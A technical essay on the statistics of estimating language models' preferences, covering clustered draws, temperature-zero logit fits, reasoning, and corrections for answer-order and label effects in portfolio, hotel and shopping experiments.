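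GPT-4o's stated beliefs varied between identical requests even at temperature zero, probably because of OpenAI's software. Repeating a request a few times is therefore a sensible check with commercial services, although a researcher who can read the token probabilities does not need hundreds of replies.

### Residuals without randomness

As the first section explained, the residuals in Buchanan and Foster's regressions on token scores are misfit, and rerunning the same menus would reproduce them exactly. The standard errors therefore have an unusual interpretation. They indicate how far the estimates would move with other menus, provided that the misfit is unrelated to the differences in return and risk.

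The rise in κ on randomly chosen menus, reported in the previous section, suggests that this condition fails. For Qwen 3 14B, the rise is about ten times its standard error. Return and risk also explained less of the variation on these menus, 48–71% across the seven models, compared with 89–98% on the selected pairs. Part of this drop occurs because the random pairs usually differ less, which leaves less variation to explain. Even so, the results on the selected pairs make the formula appear to fit better than it does on ordinary menus.

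### Why draws from one menu belong together

Misfit also affects studies that sample answers. Suppose the fitted formula gives A a probability of 60% on some menu, but the language model actually chooses A with probability 75%. If a study draws 20 answers from that menu, they all share the same 15-point error. The analyst has only the fitted probability, and the draws' deviations from it are correlated, even though the draws are independent given the true probability.

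Let s² be the variance of a single deviation and ρ the correlation between two deviations from the same menu. With J menus and n draws from each, every menu contributes n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. The average deviation therefore has the variance

s² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / (Jn)

Independent draws would give a variance of s²/(Jn), so the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For 400 menus, 20 draws each and ρ = 0.1, it equals 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 8,000 draws carry as much information as about 2,760 independent draws, and standard errors computed without clustering by menu are too small by a factor of 1.7. The slopes on return and risk lose roughly as much precision, because both attributes are constant across all the draws from a menu.

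Even a correlation of 0.1 means that, when the share is near 60%, the model's true probabilities scatter around the fitted ones with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. An analyst can detect this from the observed shares, which would scatter by 19 points instead of the 11 that sampling alone produces.

Taking more draws from the same menus helps little. Doubling the draws to 40 per menu raises the effective sample size from 2,760 to 3,270 independent draws, and no number of draws from these 400 menus can raise it above 4,000. Spreading the original 8,000 draws over 800 menus gives 4,210. A single draw from each of 8,000 menus would avoid clustering, but the analyst could then no longer tell misfit from draw noise.

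*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for simulated people instead of menus. If λ is the ratio of the draw variance to the variance between units, n units with K draws each are worth n/(1 + λ/K) units without draw noise. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 9, so 400 menus with 20 draws each are worth about 276 menus with known probabilities. Persson and colleagues expect 5 to 10 draws per unit to remove most of the loss, which is true when λ is small. With λ = 9, 400 menus with 10 draws each are worth only about 211 menus with known probabilities.

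When an analyst uses a model's answers to predict something else, such as people's choices, draw noise biases the estimated relationship towards zero rather than only making it less precise. In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise, Persson and colleagues estimated a true effect of 0.30 as about 0.02 with one draw per unit and 0.28 with 200 draws.

Buchanan and Foster's likelihood for the commercial models treats all draws as independent given return, risk and position, and they do not mention clustering by menu. Their standard error for κ is 0.006 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.046 for GPT-4o, although both models have a κ near 0.4 and answered each of the same menus 20 times. Sampling alone should give the two models similar standard errors, so the published figures probably come from different calculations. A simple remedy is to resample whole menus, keeping all draws from a menu and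 its mirror together, and re-estimate κ and β each time.

### Fitting a logit model at temperature zero

At temperature zero the draw noise disappears, and a deterministic model gives one answer per menu. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* nevertheless fits a logit model to such answers. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 dilemmas. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. Dividing an attribute's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay for that attribute, in Hong Kong dollars.

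The paper defends the fit by arguing, as mentioned in the first section, that the error stands for unobserved variation across dilemmas. That works for human travellers, who may care about things that nobody recorded, but in this experiment the researchers wrote the prompts. All seven attributes appear in the regression, and the rest of the text is constant. A deterministic model's answer can therefore depend only on the seven attributes and their arrangement in the prompt. Whatever the formula fails to predict is misfit, for example because the value of an attribute depends on the price level.

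The distinction matters because the logit model assumes that errors are independent of the attributes, and misfit may not be. For example, a language model's choices might imply that club access is worth HK$600 when rooms cost around HK$1,800, and HK$1,200 when they cost around HK$3,000. A formula with one constant value for club access would give an estimate between the two, depending on the mix of cheap and expensive rooms in the dilemmas. A different price range would then change the estimated preference even if the language model stayed the same.

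In one of the paper's robustness checks, the pooled estimates in ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 stayed close to those at temperature zero, which supports the claim that token sampling is not the main source of the error. Another check replaced the 240 dilemmas with a new random set. If the error behaved like independent noise, the estimates should have moved only as much as their standard errors allow. Gemini's estimates stayed similar except for the value of a higher floor, GPT-4o's moved more, and Llama's were the least stable. The paper compares these shifts with the spread across paraphrases, not with standard errors, so the check is not a formal test. A stronger test would add squared prices and products of attributes to the formula. If these terms predict answers that the original formula got wrong, the error is not independent noise.

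The size of the coefficients also means something different at temperature zero. In the previous section, a logit fit recovered κ/τ. Here, multiplying every token score by ten would not change any answer, so the answers contain no information about κ, and the size of the coefficients instead reflects how well the formula predicts the answers. With attributes measured in standard deviations, the price coefficient was −1.17 for Llama, −3.12 for GPT-4o and −13.25 for Gemini, and the pseudo-R² rose in the same order, from 0.63 to 0.80 to 0.92. Gemini's coefficient is eleven times Llama's, but that does not show that Gemini gives price eleven times as much weight. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the formula fit perfectly and there was no finite estimate.

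Ratios of coefficients, such as willingness to pay, don't have this problem because the common scale cancels. They can describe a deterministic model's average trade-off if the misfit is unrelated to the attributes.

### Answers reached through reasoning

So far each answer has followed directly from the prompt. A model that reasons first writes a text r and then chooses, so the probability of A is an average over all the texts it might write:

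P(A) = Σ P(r) · P(A | r)

For any one text, the probabilities of the final letter follow the softmax, but their average over texts generally does not follow a logit model in the utility difference. For example, if a fifth of the texts contain an arithmetic slip that always leads to B, A's share cannot exceed 80%, even when A is so much better that a logit model predicts a share close to 100%.

The average need not rescale with temperature either, because τ also changes which texts the model writes. For example, 40% of the texts might open with a remark about risk and almost always end in A, while the other 60% open with a remark about return and end in A 45% of the time. At τ = 1, A's share is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45, or 67%. If one token decides the opening, the probabilities of the two openings become 31% and 69% at τ = 0.5, and texts that open with return now end in A 40% of the time. A's overall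 share falls to 59%. As τ approaches zero, the model always opens with return and always chooses B. Under the rule for a single token, A's share would instead be 80% at τ = 0.5 and 100% near zero. The answer at temperature zero can therefore differ from the most frequent answer at τ = 1.

Token probabilities lose much of their advantage here. Once the model has written a text that favors A, the probability of the letter A is close to 1, so recording it adds little to recording the letter itself. In the variance formula above, b(1 − b) is almost zero and nearly all the variation lies between texts. Computing P(A) exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible. The model and its sampling settings still fix P(A) in advance, but repeated draws are now the only practical way to estimate it.

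Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment with four open-weight models and a prompt that asked for an explanation before the choice.

| Model | κ, direct answer | κ, after reasoning | β, direct answer | β, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
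| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Reasoning roughly doubled κ for Qwen and multiplied it by almost five for Llama, but hardly changed it for Gemma. Buchanan and Foster conclude that reasoning generally makes choices more deterministic. But we would also expect κ to rise if the written conclusion simply pushed the scores of the two letters apart, so a larger κ doesn't show that the model would reach the same conclusion if it wrote out its reasoning again.

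After reasoning, risk aversion fell by over 40% for Llama and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for Gemma and Qwen. Gemma replaced Ministral as the most risk-averse of the four. The estimates after reasoning have no standard errors, so the smaller changes may not be meaningful, but the drops for Llama and Ministral are large. They imply that an estimate from one-letter answers may not describe the same model when it reasons before acting as an agent. Reasoning also changed the position term, which is discussed in the next section.

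### Probability outside the menu

Even a direct answer can begin with a token that is not a label. Llama 3.1 70B gave such tokens 24% of its probability with Buchanan and Foster's original prompt and 33% when they reworded it. The figure was 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, 3–4% for the two Claude models, and below 1% for the other eight models.

Buchanan and Foster count this as a failure of completeness, the axiom that a chooser can rank the options, but they attribute some of it to formatting. Models often learn to format text with symbols, so an asterisk that starts bold type may come before the letter. Such a reply still contains a choice, but it appears one token later. GPT-4o did this in the diaper study, where most replies put two asterisks before the brand.

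Analysts who drop tokens other than A and B assume that replies beginning with those tokens would split between A and B in the same way as the rest. Suppose 24% of the first-token probability falls on other tokens and A gets 60% of the remainder. A's final share could then be anywhere from about 46% to 70%, depending on how the other replies end, so the first-token probabilities only set-identify it. Letting the model finish a few dozen of these replies would narrow the range and take little compute.

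The first token can also be useless for measuring the choice. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, the ten most common reply patterns covered about 95% of the runs, and none began with a brand. The first token was usually "I", so its probability reflected GPT-4o's phrasing rather than its demand for diapers. The study avoided this by finding the token that settled each choice.

Buchanan and Foster solve it differently for open-weight models by placing the words "I choose Option" at the start of the model's own reply. For commercial models, they put the same words at the end of the user's prompt, which leaves the model freer to begin its reply another way. Forcing the first token to be a letter makes the measurement easy, but the letter may differ from the answer the model would write if it were not forced. The change in β after reasoning is indirect evidence of such differences. A direct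 check would compare the forced letters with complete written answers to the same menus.

### Three wordings of the same menus

Buchanan and Foster tested the seven open-weight models on a compact version of their menus, in addition to the original wording and the synonyms described in the previous section. The compact version kept the same numbers but listed each option in a line such as "A: expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of β across the wordings, computed from their estimates.

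| Model | β, original | β, compact | β, synonyms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0040 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.0003 |
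| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0003 |

None of the 21 standard errors exceeds 0.0004. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original wording gives a 95% interval of about 0.0083 to 0.0099, and the other two estimates lie far outside it. With the compact wording, the fitted model gave risk almost no weight. The quality of fit did not reveal this change, because return and risk explained 89% of the variation in score gaps with both the original and the compact wording.

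The differences are large enough to change decisions. In the first section's example, with B's standard deviation at 30%, A has the higher utility if β exceeds 0.0076. The estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B prefers A in the original wording and B in the other two.

A model with parameters that vary by wording would express this uncertainty. It writes the risk aversion in wording w as

β(w) = β̄ + δ(w)

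and estimates the average β̄ together with the standard deviation of the departures δ(w). For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over the three wordings is 0.0050. With a standard deviation of 0.0045 and only three wordings, a 95% interval for β̄ runs from about −0.006 to 0.016. It includes zero, so these data do not establish that the model is risk-averse across wordings in general. The same calculation for Gemma 4 31B gives 0.0038 to 0.0054, which supports a fairly stable preference. These intervals are rough, because they treat three deliberately chosen wordings as a random sample from all reasonable ones. Narrowing Llama's interval to about ±0.002 would take some 20 wordings if the spread stayed the same. More menus or more draws in the original wording would not help.

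A mixed logit is a logit model whose parameters vary, and econometricians normally use it to model differences between people. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* rejects it because each fit concerns one language model, not a population. The variation across wordings is a reason to reconsider using a mixed logit. Across the study's three paraphrases of its hotel prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates changed little, but Llama 3.3 70B's varied widely and some turned negative.

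Rewording a prompt is a test of this kind only if the content stays the same. In the hotel prompt, a long clause described the breakfast and cocktails that came with club access. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to pay for the club dropped from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The shorter prompt gave the model less information about the club, so part of the drop may be a sensible response to a vaguer offer. Buchanan and Foster's wordings all give the same two numbers per portfolio, so differences in results between them are harder to justify as a response to content.

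Whether wording counts as noise depends on how the estimate will be used. A bank that always sends the same prompt needs the β for that prompt and can ignore variation across other wordings. Someone who claims that a model is risk-averse, without specifying a prompt, needs the average β across wordings and its spread.

### Access to probabilities and temperature

Open-weight models give researchers full control over the scores and the temperature. Commercial models offer less consistent access, and published accounts conflict. Buchanan and Foster, who tested models available in June 2026, state that OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces expose no token probabilities. They obtained first-token probabilities only from Google, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. However, *From Model Choice to Model Belief* retrieved GPT-4o's token probabilities from OpenAI in 2025 by switching on a single option, and it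 includes the code. Access can differ by model, date and interface, so researchers should send a test request before designing a study that relies on token probabilities.

Some providers also restrict the temperature setting. The temperature sweeps described earlier could not go above 1 on Anthropic's interface. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because those models did not accept a temperature of zero.

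Reasoning models pose the greatest difficulty. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* points out that an interface may return only the final output and hide the reasoning, as with OpenAI's o3 family. Even if the interface reported the probability of the final letter, that probability would depend on reasoning the researcher cannot see. Asking for the decision before the explanation makes the deciding token easy to find, but the model can then skip reasoning that would have led to a different choice.

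For such models, the practical option is to sample complete answers at whatever temperature the provider sets. If that temperature is unknown, the scale of the fitted coefficients has no clear interpretation, although their ratios may still have one. Requests are best used to cover many menus in several wordings, with just enough repeated draws per prompt to measure the draw noise.

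## How answer order and option labels enter the estimates

Swapping two options in a list often changes which one a language model picks, even though the options themselves stay the same. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) described this for quiz questions, with an example from GPT-4, and similar effects appear in choices between portfolios, hotel rooms and products. The position term b in the log-odds equation represents these effects. An analyst can remove b by showing each menu in both orders, but only if they average the log-odds. Averaging choice shares instead makes a strong position effect look like a weak preference.

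### The mirror correction

Call the two portfolios X and Y, so that A and B refer only to the labels. Let the temperature be 1, and write D for the content gap κ · [V(X) − V(Y)]. The log-odds of answering A rather than B are then

g(XY) = D + b, with X listed first as A

g(YX) = −D + b, with Y listed first as A

In the mirrored menu, D changes sign because X now carries the other letter, while b still favours the first place and the letter A. Half the difference between the two gaps therefore gives the content gap, and half the sum gives the position term:

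[g(XY) − g(YX)] / 2 = D

[g(XY) + g(YX)] / 2 = b

If the gaps are 4 and 2, for example, D is 1 and b is 3. The model mostly answers A in both orders, but the drop from 4 to 2 shows that it leans towards X. For their open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster compute the half-difference for every menu and then regress it on the differences in return and risk.

The correction assumes that b adds to the content gap and has the same size in both orders. A single mirrored pair cannot test this, because its two equations can always be solved for the two unknowns, D and b. Suppose the model favours the first position by 3 when the safer portfolio is there, but only by 1 when the riskier one is. If X is the safer portfolio and D is 1, the two gaps are 4 and 0, and the half-difference is 2, which is twice the true preference for safety.

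### Averaging shares instead of log-odds

With D = 1 and b = 3, the model picks X in 98.2% of draws when X comes first and in 11.9% when X comes second. The mean share is 55.1%, a log-odds gap of 0.20 instead of 1. An analyst who pools the answers from both orders would call the model almost indifferent, although it would choose X in 73.1% of draws without the position effect.

The distortion has a closed form. If P is the mean share of X over the two orders, then

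log [P/(1 − P)] = D + log [(cosh b + exp D) / (1 + exp D · cosh b)]

where cosh b is the average of exp b and exp(−b). At b = 0 the second term disappears, and as b grows the whole expression approaches zero. The table gives the log-odds gap that pooled shares imply for several true content gaps.

| True content gap D | Implied gap, b = 1 | Implied gap, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
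| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 1.86 |

Pooling shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the error does not cancel when the analyst divides one slope by another. Suppose a model has κ = 1, β = 0.005 and b = 3, and that the portfolios differ only in return, by 4 points, on some menus and only in R, by 200, on others. The true content gaps are 4 and 1, but the gaps estimated from pooled shares are 1.86 and 0.20. Dividing the slopes then gives an estimate of β of about 0.0022, less than half its true value.

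Pooling preserves the direction of a preference, because the mean share exceeds 50% exactly when D is positive. It also gives the right figure, 55.1%, for a shop that shuffles its listings and wants to predict sales.

Averaging log-odds is easy when the researcher can read token scores. With sampled answers, an observed share of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. If the true share is 98.2%, 20 draws all give the same letter about 70% of the time. A logit fit with an intercept b for the letter A avoids this problem, provided that b is the same in all menus.

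Another method works even if b differs between menus. The analyst pairs each draw from one order with a draw from the other and keeps only the pairs in which the model picked the same portfolio twice. For these pairs,

log [P(X twice) / P(Y twice)] = (D + b) + (D − b) = 2D

In the example, the model picks X twice in 11.7% of pairs and Y twice in 1.6%. The ratio is 7.39, its logarithm is 2, and half of that recovers D = 1. Econometricians use the same method on panel data to remove constants that differ between people. But the analyst discards 87% of the pairs here, so strong position effects still reduce precision.

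### Reading "always A" as indifference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, sampled ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. They then added up the counts from both orders and fitted a probit-type model in which each event has its own mean utility and variance.

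They defend the pooling by arguing that order effects reflect indifference, because a model that must answer A or B but has no preference settles on one letter, and that pooling correctly turns this habit into a 50–50 split. They offer three pieces of evidence. In five low-confidence pairs drawn at random for each model, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards B, whichever event had that label. Across many models, utilities fitted to pooled answers predicted held-out choices better than utilities fitted without pooling. Finally, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

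An additive position term b predicts the same three results. If b favours A, the model picks A in both orders when the content gap D is smaller than b in size, and otherwise follows content. At $3,000, the answers about the car show only that D is between −b and b. Together, the answers show only that the sum GPT-4o would value as much as the car is between $1,000 and $10,000. Treating the $3,000 answers as a 50–50 split sets that sum at exactly $3,000, which the answers don't support.

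The improvement in held-out accuracy does not distinguish between the two explanations either. A utility model without a position term cannot reproduce answers that depend on position, so pooling should improve its fit whatever causes the dependence. Adding a position term to the utility model and fitting it to the unpooled answers would give a more informative comparison.

Pooling also makes weak preferences hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With ten draws per order, the 55.1% share from the earlier example has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so the analyst could not tell it from an even split. The model can fit such a split with either two similar mean utilities or large variances, so part of the position effect may appear in the estimates as choice noise.

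The rankings are more reliable, because pooling preserves the direction of preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Such high accuracy supports a stable order of preference, but b could still be large and the distances between utilities badly distorted.

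*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* treats order effects as a threat to the estimates rather than as a sign of indifference. Its choice model includes an intercept for the room's place in the list. The intercept was modest for Llama 3.3 70B and close to zero for GPT-4o, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. The smaller model's answers may contain no usable information about the rooms, in which case no correction can recover a willingness to pay from them. This explanation is simpler than indifference, which would mean that the model has no preference between any two rooms at any price.

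A direct test would include a reply for indifference. *The Order Effect* (2025) used this format on 1,958 pairs of written answers. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to predict which answer a human judge would prefer, or reply "No Preference". In the car example, the results would support Mazeika and colleagues if GPT-4o switched from A to "No Preference" at $3,000 and nowhere else. If it instead named the same item in both orders, the forced choice had hidden a real preference. The extra reply also changes the set of options, so the test would be suggestive rather than decisive.

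### Identical portfolios

A menu that offers the same thing twice is the clearest case of indifference. Buchanan and Foster included 170 such menus, one for each portfolio in their grid, and scored the responses with an index equal to twice the probability of the less favoured letter, so an even split scores 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, a split of about 58 to 42, but Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.000. The five commercial models scored between 0.000 and 0.072, so they chose the less favoured letter at most 3.6% of the time.

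The table compares the position term on these menus with the estimates from ordinary trade-offs. A positive value indicates a bias towards the first option, labelled A. The column for identical portfolios shows only a lower bound on the size of the term, calculated from the average index. The column in points of return shows b divided by κ on the selected menus. Buchanan and Foster tested reasoning on four of the models.

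| Model | b, selected menus | Same, in points of return | b, random menus | Size of b, identical portfolios | b after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 3.1 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 1.9 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.4 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.38 | 2.2 | 1.60 | 7.7 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | 1.0 | −0.99 | 4.9 | −1.14 |
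| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.4 | −0.72 | over 10 | – |

For most models, b is far larger on identical portfolios than on trade-offs. If b were constant at 1.38, Qwen 3 14B would answer A in 80% of draws on identical portfolios, but it gives one letter in more than 99.9%. This is evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation, since the tendency to pick one letter is stronger when the options are identical. However, a model may recognise identical portfolios from their matching numbers, and it may not treat two different portfolios of equal value the same way.

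Qwen 3 8B shows how much b can depend on the menus. It favoured the first option (b = 0.30) on the menus that Buchanan and Foster selected for efficient estimation, but the second (b = −0.97) on a random set from the same grid. Ten such random sets gave values between −1.06 and −0.92, so the reversal was not an accident of one set. Each figure is an average over a particular collection of menus, not a general measure of the model's position bias.

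Written reasoning did not remove the effect. It raised b in three models, to 15 times its former size in Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasons may rationalise a choice that position has already determined. Since a written conclusion pushes the two letters' scores apart, a few texts favouring whichever portfolio comes first could also change the average substantially.

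### Does the position effect matter to an investor?

Figures in Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradict their claim that models show the position bias only when the portfolios are identical. They argue that the bias has "no economic consequence" because the investor receives the same portfolio under either letter, but this is true only when the portfolios are identical.

The appendix reports how often each of the seven open-weight models scored the same position higher in both orders, so that position rather than content determined the preferred portfolio. Each model was tested on 180 mirrored pairs for each of three kinds of menu, or 1,260 pairs per kind across all models.

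| Kind of menu | Pairs decided by position | Average size of the content gap |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Nearly equal utility under the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

No model chose a clearly worse portfolio because of its position. On ordinary trade-offs, position determined the choice in about 176 of the 1,260 pairs, with rates from 4% for Gemma 4 31B to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. In those pairs, reversing the list changes which portfolio the investor gets.

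These rates understate the effect on sampled answers, because they count only cases in which reversing the order changes which option scores higher. For Llama 3.1 70B and the example menu from the first section, the riskier portfolio has an estimated content gap of 0.80, which is larger than the position term of 0.59, so it scores higher in both orders. At a temperature of 1, however, its share falls from 80% when it is listed first to 55% when it is listed second, so reversing the list would change the portfolio of about one investor in four.

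Dividing b by κ expresses the position effect as annual return. Listing a portfolio first affects Llama 3.1 70B's choices as much as raising that portfolio's annual return by 3.6 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent is 4.5 points. The 8B model does best on identical portfolios, but only because its token scores respond weakly to everything, including position. b/κ is therefore a better measure of how far position can distort a decision than the split on identical options.

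Even if position mainly decides choices between options with nearly equal utility under the model's own utility function, this limits the loss only for an investor who shares the model's preferences. A much more risk-averse investor may care a great deal about which of those options is chosen.

### A constant, a varying term or a tie-breaking rule

A constant b can explain the rise from 0% to 14% to 42%, because position decides a pair whenever the content gap is smaller than b, and small gaps are more common on close menus. The rise might also mean that models use position to break ties. The half-sum of the mirrored gaps distinguishes the two explanations. It is the same on every menu if b is constant, but under a tie-breaking rule it is large where the content gap is near zero and small elsewhere.

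To check for such changes, Buchanan and Foster sorted random menus into three groups by predicted difficulty. For the two Llama models, the highest and lowest group averages of b differed by 0.10 or less, so a constant is a reasonable approximation on their trade-off menus. For Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 2 9B, the differences were 0.85 and 0.90, larger than the average position terms.

Difficulty is not the only thing that b may depend on. For Qwen 3 14B, the advantage of the first place weakens as the average risk of the menu rises. A simple mechanism could produce this. Suppose that the model gives the utility of the first option an extra weight w. The half-difference and the half-sum then become

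half-difference = κ · (1 + w/2) · [V(X) − V(Y)]

half-sum = κ · w · [V(X) + V(Y)] / 2

The half-sum falls as the portfolios become less attractive, so b appears to vary with the menu. The half-difference overstates κ by the factor 1 + w/2, but β remains correct because the factor multiplies the slopes on return and risk equally.

A varying b has little effect on estimates from token scores, because each menu and its mirror share the same b and the half-difference removes it within each pair. The estimates for Qwen 3 8B support this. Between the selected and the random menus, b changed sign but β stayed at 0.0031.

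Estimates from sampled answers are more vulnerable if the analyst fits a single intercept, as Buchanan and Foster do for the commercial models. Suppose D is 1 on every menu, while b is 3 on half of them and −3 on the other half. The fitted intercept is zero, X's overall share is 55.1% in either position, and the estimated content gap is again 0.20 rather than 1. Letting the intercept depend on the menu's average return and risk would reduce this error, and the method based on matching pairs of draws would remove it.

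A sharper test for tie-breaking would raise one attribute, such as the sum of money offered against the car, in small steps and plot the half-sum at each step. A peak where the half-difference crosses zero would indicate a tie-breaking rule, and a flat line would indicate a constant. The test needs token scores, or shares that are not close to 0% or 100%. GPT-4o's uniform answers at $3,000, for example, give only a lower bound on b.

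### Separating place from label

When researchers swap the two portfolios but always list A before B, the first option is always labelled A. The half-sum then measures p + l, where p is the advantage of being listed first and l is the advantage of the letter A. To separate p from l, researchers also need menus that list B first. The log-odds gap in favour of X in each of the four prompts is as follows.

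| Order of the list | Log-odds of X over Y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: X, then B: Y | D + p + l | 4 |
| A: Y, then B: X | D − p − l | −2 |
| B: X, then A: Y | D + p − l | 2 |
| B: Y, then A: X | D − p + l | 0 |

The average of the four gaps is D, which is 1 in the example. The position effect p is the sum of the two gaps with X in first place minus the sum of the other two, divided by four, which gives 2. The same calculation for l, using the two gaps in which X carries the letter A, gives 1. The ordinary mirrored pair consists of the top two rows, which give the sum b = p + l = 3 but not p and l separately.

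Because there are four gaps and only three unknowns, the gaps can also be used to test the model. If the effects add up, the top two gaps must have the same sum as the bottom two, as they do here. Unequal sums would show that the content gap or the position effects change when the letters run backwards, which may happen because lists that start with B are rare in ordinary text. The test cannot detect a place effect that depends on which portfolio comes first, because that would change both sums equally.

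*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) similarly tested models of the Llama 2 generation and commercial models on multiple-choice questions, measuring their sensitivity to the option symbols, to the order and to both together. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) audited order and the mapping of letters to verdicts separately. It found no effect of the mapping and little effect of order on most models. Order did affect GPT-5-mini, which moved towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its verdict freely, but towards the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and 23.3 points in a yes/no question. A position term estimated from one answer format may therefore have the wrong sign in another.

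Buchanan and Foster report in a footnote that using randomly chosen tokens as labels made no meaningful difference, but they give no figures. Mazeika and colleagues compared label pairs such as A/B, Red/Blue and 1/2 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted utilities correlated strongly. Because Mazeika and colleagues pool both orders, a tendency to choose one label would largely cancel out before the comparison. The correlations support a stable ranking of the events, but the labels could still affect individual answers.

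Some studies randomise the labels instead of estimating their effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, in several wordings and with random identifiers. Randomisation stops a label from consistently helping one item, but the label effect still varies from prompt to prompt. If the analyst pools the answers, this variation shrinks the estimated preferences in the same way as a position term.

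### Position on a shopping page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock web shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, without letter labels. A language model receives a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The experiment covered eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with 500 random scenarios in each. The researchers shuffled the products and changed their prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags in every scenario.

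With more than two places, each place has its own term. The log-odds of X over Y are D plus the term for X's place minus the term for Y's place. Averaging the log-odds over arrangements in which every product appears in every place equally often cancels these terms. Allouah and colleagues instead estimated them in a logit model, along with coefficients for the product attributes. The row and column coefficients are relative to the bottom row and the fourth column.

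| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Column 1 | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Column 2 | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Column 3 | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Price rise that the top row offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. If eight identical products filled the page, Claude would choose the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37% of the time.

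The last row of the table, like b/κ, is based on a ratio of coefficients, so the scale cancels and the figures are comparable across models. For Claude, moving an option to the top row raises its utility by 1.224, and multiplying its price by 2.13 lowers its utility by the same amount, because exp(1.224/1.623) = 2.13.

Shuffling the products makes position unrelated to price or quality, so position effects cannot be mistaken for a preference between products. The position terms are still necessary because, without them, the logit model would absorb these effects into its noise term, and the coefficients on price and rating would shrink, just as the content gap shrinks when shares are pooled.

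Telling the models not to be influenced by position had a limited effect. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1, from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini, and from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude. Allouah and colleagues describe Claude's change as not statistically significant, but it is more than three times its standard error if the two runs were independent. With the instruction, being in the top row still offset a price rise of about 80% for Claude.

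Adding that the user was price-sensitive worked much better, mainly because it strengthened the response to content. Claude's top-row coefficient roughly halved to 0.602, while its price coefficient more than tripled in size to −5.644. As a result, the price increase that a top-row position could offset fell to about 11%. Estimates made under a vague instruction may therefore overstate how much position matters for users who say what they want.

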